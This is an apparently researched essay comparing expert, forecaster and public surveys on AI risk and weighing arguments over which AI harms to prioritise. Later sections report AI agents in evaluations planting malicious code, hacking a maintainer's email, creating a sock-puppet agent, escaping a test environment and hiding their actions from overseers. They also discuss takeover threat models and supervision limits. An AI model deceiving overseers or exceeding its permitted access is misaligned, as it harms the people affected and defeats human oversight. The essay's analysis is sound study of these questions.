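The AI experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was eight times as high. For 2030, the experts' estimates were 35 times as high for catastrophe and 200 times as high for extinction. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters.

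In the teams' written arguments, forecasters who favored a low estimate argued that killing people in remote places would be hard in practice and that people would probably defend themselves, and they expected that nobody would let AI run critical systems. Those who favored a higher estimate argued that people would hand over those systems because AI ran them more efficiently, that an AI might act first to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

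The choice of participants may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This suggests that a different selection of AI experts might have given lower figures. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because people may join such a movement after concluding that AI is dangerous.

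The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other participants would forecast and earned a higher score for predicting them accurately. People who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other's opinions.

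The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of the dispute. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times higher than the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Differences in how surveys define a catastrophe can't explain that gap, because both groups took part in the same study.

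### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters underestimated it more, and language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

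This matters for the catastrophe forecasts because the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress lowered their estimates of the risk. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

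The accuracy check can't determine who is right about catastrophes. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability that none would happen by the end of 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only 1.003 times as high as the experts did.

The writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. Superforecasters had predicted, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still guessed too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard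 mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 had looked more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. This miss matters because hacking is one of the abilities most directly connected to harm.

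People can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the damage it will cause, because better models also help defenders. But experts who gave LEAP a higher risk estimate for a scenario of rapid progress should now consider that scenario more likely than they did. The scenario is still extreme, and a high score in mathematics does not mean that AI can match the best people at physical work.

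### Epidemics that people cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident, and then revised their estimates under various assumptions. The middle column below gives the experts' medians, and the last column gives the corresponding chance over ten years if the annual chance stayed the same.

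| Assumption | Chance in 2028 | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards are protections that stop users from getting round a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these together would remove almost all of the added risk. The screening law does not depend on AI companies, which may matter if dangerous models become available for anyone to download.

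OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, in a test that the institute ran with SecureBio, though most participants had expected this only after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the annual risk at 1.5%, but the experts may have assumed that any AI able to pass the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, held a few months after o3 passed, found no significant benefit from AI on its core laboratory tasks. The influenza assumption is closer to the actual danger, but the trial's results fell far short of it, since few novices with AI completed even the core tasks.

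### What AI researchers worry about most

Cian O'Donovan and a team at University College London asked AI researchers what they fear, without asking them to predict anything. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that probability questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the final data set has 4,260 responses from people working in more than 90 countries.

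The researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by topic:

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
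| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it gets from media and policymakers. The figure shows that few researchers think of extinction first. But no topic reached 11%, so the same reasoning would also count against attention to malicious use, since almost 90% of researchers are most worried about something else.

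The ranking also depends on how the team divided the answers. Alignment and control, existential risk, disempowerment (1.0%) and advanced AI (2.0%) are separate topics, although someone worried about losing control of a superintelligent system could come under any of them. Together they make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use, and probably a little less because one answer could count under up to three topics. The team does combine topics elsewhere, reporting that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about control. She also found that people who wrote "misuse" seldom explained who would misuse what.

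A second question in the same survey gave researchers a list of possible negative effects to choose from, and this produced a different order. They most often selected disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Very few had mentioned cybercrime unprompted; fraud made up 0.9% of the written answers and security 1.2%.

The researchers were also fairly optimistic. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that the researchers who chose to respond may not represent the field.

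### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the reasoning behind their opinions. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

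The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Field infers that unfamiliarity with safety research strongly affects how people judge the risk. That is plausible, but the influence could also run the other way, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could teach the ideas to a random half of a group of experts and see whether their estimates changed, though a change would not show that the ideas are correct.

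In a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that unease has spread, but it does not show which harm the researchers want to avoid. They could favour a slowdown to protect jobs, to prevent a catastrophe, or to give regulators time.

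### Security and foreign-policy specialists

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience in national security. They included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, and nearly a quarter had worked in government for 20 years or more. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

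Adversarial misuse, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, was the leading threat in the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and 72% of respondents put it among their top three. Automated disinformation came second. Forty percent thought AI had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050, so the typical estimate was probably below 5%. Yet among those who also gave the level of risk they would accept, 61% had an estimate at or above that level, so even a small chance was evidently too much for many of them.

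Respondents may widely recognise a danger even if few choose it as a top-three threat. Although 87% said AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. The institute suggests that a lack of technical expertise may explain the mismatch. Respondents may also have believed that AI would very likely be used this way but that a biological attack would be worse.

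The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes surveys of smaller groups about their own fields. Among 42 cybersecurity experts, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although most also expected large gains for defenders. Of the 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 64% were very or extremely concerned about AI and dual-use biology, which is research that can serve both medicine and weapons. The figure for chemistry was 41%. In a group this small, two or three people changing their answers would shift a result by about ten percentage points.

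The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, got quite different answers from 350 foreign-policy experts. Their top concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding and "regulatory capture", in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to supervise them. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also report that 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. The two groups overlap in profession, but one survey was about threats to American security and the other about how AI might change the distribution of power in the world, and each group mostly named dangers that fitted its survey's subject.

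### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls from autumn 2026 show broad worry about both jobs and control. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These shares are too close to rank one concern above the other.

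In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. "Moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so the result can't be compared with a forecaster's probability. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

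An earlier American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), asked people to rate eight specific concerns. Fake photos and audio that could manipulate an election ranked first, with almost 40% extremely concerned, followed by AI-generated calls that trick people into giving up personal information. People were less worried about robots providing health care or looking after the elderly. The ranking covers only those eight concerns, so people may fear other harms more.

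### Naming one worry and estimating a chance

A year before the University College London survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both surveys drew on people who publish AI research, so the University College London finding that 3% named existential risk as their main worry can seem to refute the earlier result.

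The two results can both be true. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that AI has a 90% chance of flooding the internet with falsehoods and a 5% chance of ending humanity. If a survey asks them for the probability of extinction, they will all say 5%. If it asks for their greatest worry, 97 might name the falsehoods, because these are nearly certain and already visible, while three name extinction because it would be so much worse. The same beliefs would make the field look alarmed about extinction on the first question and relaxed about it on the second.

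People asked what worries them most must combine likelihood, severity, nearness and perhaps their own ability to help, and their answers don't show how they weighed these factors. A probability question isolates likelihood. Someone can think a harm is improbable but grave enough to deserve more money than any other. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one from AI, yet gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among risks. They may have thought that nuclear risk already received more attention.

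However, respondents may not believe the probabilities they give. Asking for the chance of extinction can make extinction seem more plausible, and a respondent with no firm opinion may choose 5% because it sounds suitably small. Thomas Dietterich, an AI researcher, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed the subject. If he was typical of those who declined, the published figures are too high.

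The small *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) comes close to asking the same people both an open question about their concerns and a specific one about extinction. When students described their biggest concerns in their own words, extinction came fourth with 9 mentions, after misinformation (16), misuse (13) and inequality (11). Yet around 40% of the students surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There were few open-ended answers, but the results fit the idea that people can take a danger seriously without mentioning it first. The Delphi study's results on overreliance on AI show a similar mismatch.

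### What moves a ranking

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement about extinction in a YouGov poll in July 2023. The Harvard figure of 40% came a year later from younger people, most of them probably better informed about AI, so age, education and date could each have contributed to the difference. Answers also varied within a single profession. In the University College London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias.

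Survey estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is worded. The largest effect appeared in surveys of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. That is a factor of 750,000, far larger than any disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Wording affected AI researchers' answers less. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question.

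A question's form can mislead even professional forecasters. LEAP's first wave asked panellists what share of the panel would later agree that a given scenario had occurred, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the answers as the scenario's probability. But a forecaster who expects 20% of colleagues to choose "rapid progress" may personally think rapid progress has almost no chance, because some people will always disagree with the majority. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

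The University College London team published its results in March 2026 but collected the data in mid-2024, before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, came into use. Tech Brew (2025) raised this caveat when the first results appeared. Surveys from different years usually ask different people, but LEAP asked the same people twice, in mid-2025 and spring 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The scale measures importance, not harm, and the changes are modest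 for nine months of fast progress.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey, said that developers lost control of frontier models in several incidents after the survey closed, and that she was sure these incidents would have influenced the answers.

**The time horizon.** The superforecasters' medians from 2022 show how much the end date matters, along with the severity of the event:

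| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The forecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2100. They thought nuclear weapons were the more likely cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity throughout the period, though the ratio fell from fifty to less than two. The same people made all these forecasts in the same year, using the same definitions. A government planning for the next five years and a foundation planning for the century could therefore both cite them correctly and put different dangers first.

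## The dispute over which harms should come first

People disagree about which AI harms should come first partly because they consider different time horizons, but also because they disagree about the facts and about what makes one harm worse than another. Some would first try to prevent an AI takeover or human extinction. Others would start with the damage AI is already doing, or would handle its problems as they appear, as societies did with electricity. Another group worries most about a slow shift of power away from ordinary people.

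### Preventing a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if everyone survived, he would consider it a terrible outcome because humanity would no longer govern itself.

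At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained that training rewards a model for answers people like, which does not ensure that the model pursues the goals they intended. Supervision also gets harder as models improve. In *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field (2026) quotes Hinton comparing such supervision to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult".

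Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

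In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He argued that waiting for clearer signs of danger is a bad plan because AI companies' security is too weak. If a company built a dangerous system and held it back, the system might be stolen, and the company would then lose the option of slowing down.

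Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has broader priorities. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. In an October essay for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) went further and wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

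Taken literally, that rule would forbid any system with any risk, and no test can show that a risk is zero. Bengio's practical proposals are less absolute. He would license frontier AI as governments license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where regulators accept some risk of disaster. His position mainly puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Wasil and colleagues also propose.

### Stopping harms that are already happening

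Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks warnings like these misdescribe the technology. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says AI executives should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but are marketing them as all-knowing and superintelligent. She considers regulatory capture the real danger, and accuses the executives of lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

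The linguist Emily Bender shares this view. In a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", she, Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model strings together likely words without understanding them, so readers supply the meaning and may trust the text too much. In 2023 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography deserved priority over the risk of human extinction.

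These writers also argue that exaggerating AI's power causes harm directly. According to Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. A hospital manager who believes a model is nearly superhuman has less reason to pay a nurse to check its work. In an interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru adds the environmental harm of data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary.

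The case for putting present harms first is that they already have victims. Investigators can trace what happened to them, courts can assign blame, and regulators can check whether a remedy worked, none of which is possible for a takeover that has not occurred. The case is weaker when it depends on AI being incompetent. The agent that hacked a maintainer's email was unreliable but also capable, and improving its skills would not have made it safer.

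### Handling AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take another view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. A model may pass a medical exam this year, but a hospital still has to buy it, train its staff, satisfy its insurer and decide who is responsible for errors.

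Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives people time to notice and fix problems. They also argue that power comes from access as well as intelligence, and that people can withhold access. They would rely on ordinary engineering controls, such as audits, limited permissions and systems that fail safely. They would put many of the defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same message has gone to 40,000 strangers.

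Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and speed recovery whatever goes wrong. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' systems. Bengio's licensing plan could restrict AI in this way if only the largest companies could afford a licence.

The argument about adoption is convincing for hospitals but weaker for criminals, who need no insurer's approval, and for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it. It also does not cover an agent that escapes during a test, since the escape does not depend on adoption. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides accepted that AI alignment was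 unsolved and that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies will do so.

### Preventing slow structural damage

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to consider what people want. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, since a company that keeps expensive workers may lose to a competitor that replaces them.

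In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages supply 60% of the government's revenue. A general strike that stops all wages for a month costs the government 5% of its annual revenue, so it has reason to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of that money, so that wage taxes supply only 6% of revenue, the same strike costs 0.5%. People can still vote, but the government depends much more on the AI companies than on them.

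In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption interact and weaken society. Society then collapses after a shock that a healthier one would have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's harms may also worsen other existential risks.

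If harms can make one another worse, rating each one separately will understate the total. Suppose deepfakes reduce compliance with emergency instructions by 5%, and that this makes little difference in an ordinary storm. During an epidemic, the same reduction could determine whether the disease spreads. The experts in the Delphi study could record such an interaction only by guessing at its effect when they rated an individual risk.

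Both arguments are hard to test. Almost any bad news about AI fits a story of gradual decline, and neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh can say how much damage is too much. Sienicki and Sienicki also object to Kulveit's account, arguing that people may keep realistic ways of taking authority back.

### How likely are the worst outcomes?

Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In Toronto he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The two estimates are compatible, because a 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant, and he told Patel that the first-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

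His estimates are far higher than most from forecasting panels. Even in a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. His estimates are for a takeover, which could kill fewer people, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Recent incidents have not settled which harms should come first. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. About 700 AI agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to complete a test, and tried to hide what they had done. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) quotes Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who fears that vague instructions could next lead a similar swarm to attack hospitals. It also quotes Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, who considers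 the media attention to existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate, break into a real company and attempt to deceive the people watching them. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to test the models' limits and the agents were trying to finish a task. There is no sign in these reports that they sought lasting power.

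Sienicki and Sienicki explain why evidence for one step cannot establish the whole path. A local failure must have real effects, spread, defeat attempts to intervene, become a catastrophe for civilisation and then defeat attempts to recover. Extinction requires even more explanation than collapse, because people live in very different places and some might adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assign probabilities to these steps, but invented ones show why estimates differ so much. With six transitions, the chance of reaching the end is:

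| Chance of each transition, given the ones before it | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 53% |

Someone who thinks each safeguard has an even chance of working ends up with an estimate near the LEAP experts', while someone who expects each to fail nine times in ten ends up near Christiano's. The highest row of probabilities can be plausible because an AI system that could defeat every attempt at intervention could probably also defeat attempts at recovery. Once the earlier steps have happened, the later ones may therefore be close to certain, and multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were unrelated would understate the danger.

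### Scope, intensity and future generations

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about severity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grades a harm by its scope, meaning how many people and generations it affects, and by its intensity. In the version that Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce, intensity has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable one is significant but does not ruin people's quality of life, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. The examples below apply the two higher levels to AI:

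| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal: one person | A fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal a month's pay | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian |
| Local: a region or distinct group | A faulty AI system cuts a city's power for a day | A chemical attack planned with AI kills 60 people |
| Global: all or much of humanity | Office workers in most countries have to change careers | An engineered epidemic kills a tenth of humanity |
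| Trans-generational: many generations | Fake documents confuse historians for centuries | AI surveillance keeps a brutal world government in power for centuries |
| Pan-generational: nearly all future generations | Humanity loses much of its cultural heritage for good | Human extinction |

Bostrom reserves "existential risk" for the bottom right corner of the grid. The grid ranks extinction above every other harm, but it cannot rank a wider harm against a more intense one. Mass career changes affect far more people than the chemical attack, but the attack is much worse for its victims. Many disputes over present harms involve comparisons like this.

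Permanent disempowerment is also hard to place on the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as an existential outcome even if people remain alive and prosperous. But comfortable people with no say over their future have not suffered a drastic fall in quality of life in the ordinary sense, so their loss might count as endurable. Christiano and Kulveit would object, because they think self-government matters in itself.

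Bostrom's argument for putting extinction first depends heavily on people not yet born. In a 2013 paper he supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save an expected 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8).

That conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The same population has 10 million births a year. If a future life counts for 1% less with each year of delay, all future lives count for 10 million ÷ 0.01, or one billion, which is less than the number of people alive today. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. Even without discounting, though, other dangers reduce the number of future lives to expect. If those dangers gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction every century,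 its expected future would be about 10,000 years and 100 billion lives. That is still more than ten times the present population, but only one hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

Irreversibility is a different reason to act early. As Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. This is true regardless of how much value we place on future people. An irreversible harm is not necessarily severe, since the leak of a medical record is also irreversible. Irreversibility mainly affects timing, because it is reasonable to wait and see what happens with a bad recruiting tool, but doing so would be disastrous when the harm is extinction.

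### Certain small harms and uncertain vast ones

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. It challenges the need to choose between short-term and long-term risks, and appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. For example, airline passengers accept the cost of life jackets even though almost no flight lands on water.

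Under this principle, even a tiny chance of extinction can outrank harms that are certain. Suppose AI is certain to kill 1,000 people a year through accidents and bad advice. An annual chance of 1 in 8 million of killing all 8 billion people would produce the same expected number of deaths. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too, the chance need only be about 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 8 million from one of 1 in 8 billion by studying AI, so at this level the ranking depends on numbers that are essentially guesses. A method that always favours the largest imaginable disaster would also give priority to any stranger's threat to destroy a large enough universe.

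Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the value of future generations, because his probabilities are high. If AI had a 10% chance of taking over in the next year, and one takeover in ten killed everyone, the expected deaths would be 80 million among people alive now. Anyone who accepted those figures would put takeover first even if they counted only those people. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, gave extinction from AI by 2030 a chance of one in a million, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At that level, ongoing harms could plausibly matter as much, and the ranking would depend on how much weight future people get, so the philosophical dispute matters most to people who think the risk is small.

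Some reasons for putting one harm ahead of another do not depend on expected deaths. A court owes something to a family that lost its benefits because of a faulty program, and it cannot meet that duty by funding research on AI takeover. Someone who accepts a small chance of killing everybody imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Bengio's refusal to accept any level of catastrophic risk makes more sense as a claim about consent than as a calculation of expected deaths.

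### The largest harm or the one people can reduce

Even a correct ranking by size would not show where to spend money. In an invented example, a government has $50 million for one of two programmes:

| | Dangerous medical advice from chatbots | AI-assisted epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over ten years | 4,000 | 100,000 (a 1% chance of 10 million) |
| Share the programme would prevent | 50% | 1% |
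| Expected lives saved | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The epidemic accounts for 25 times as many expected deaths, but the programme on medical advice saves twice as many lives. If the epidemic programme prevented 3% of the expected deaths instead of 1%, it would save 3,000 lives and come first. The government could check the 50% figure for medical advice within a few years by counting deaths. It would probably never learn whether the figure for epidemics was 1% or 3%, because an epidemic is unlikely either way.

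Officials who must show results will prefer programmes whose results they can measure. Results are easier to measure for present harms, which gives those harms an advantage that may have nothing to do with their importance. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience partly avoids this problem. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer against criminals, faulty updates and rogue agents, and its managers can use a drill to test whether it can.

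Some measures also appeal to people with opposite rankings. Gebru wants AI companies to be liable for faulty products under existing laws. Bengio wants compulsory liability insurance so that companies have a reason to develop AI safely. An insurer would have to consider both chatbots that defame people and AI agents that escape human control, although no insurer could cover human extinction. People disagree more about pausing frontier AI. A pause makes sense if an AI takeover is close, but it would do little for someone whom an existing system has already refused a loan.

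### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of extinction warnings often claim that the warnings distract from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI in war while executives get rich. The claim is about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

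*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with opening text about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

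Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. Some questions asked whether AI was capable of causing a problem, others how likely the problem was within ten years, and others how significant its impact would be. The existential headlines did raise belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. These were the changes:

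| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

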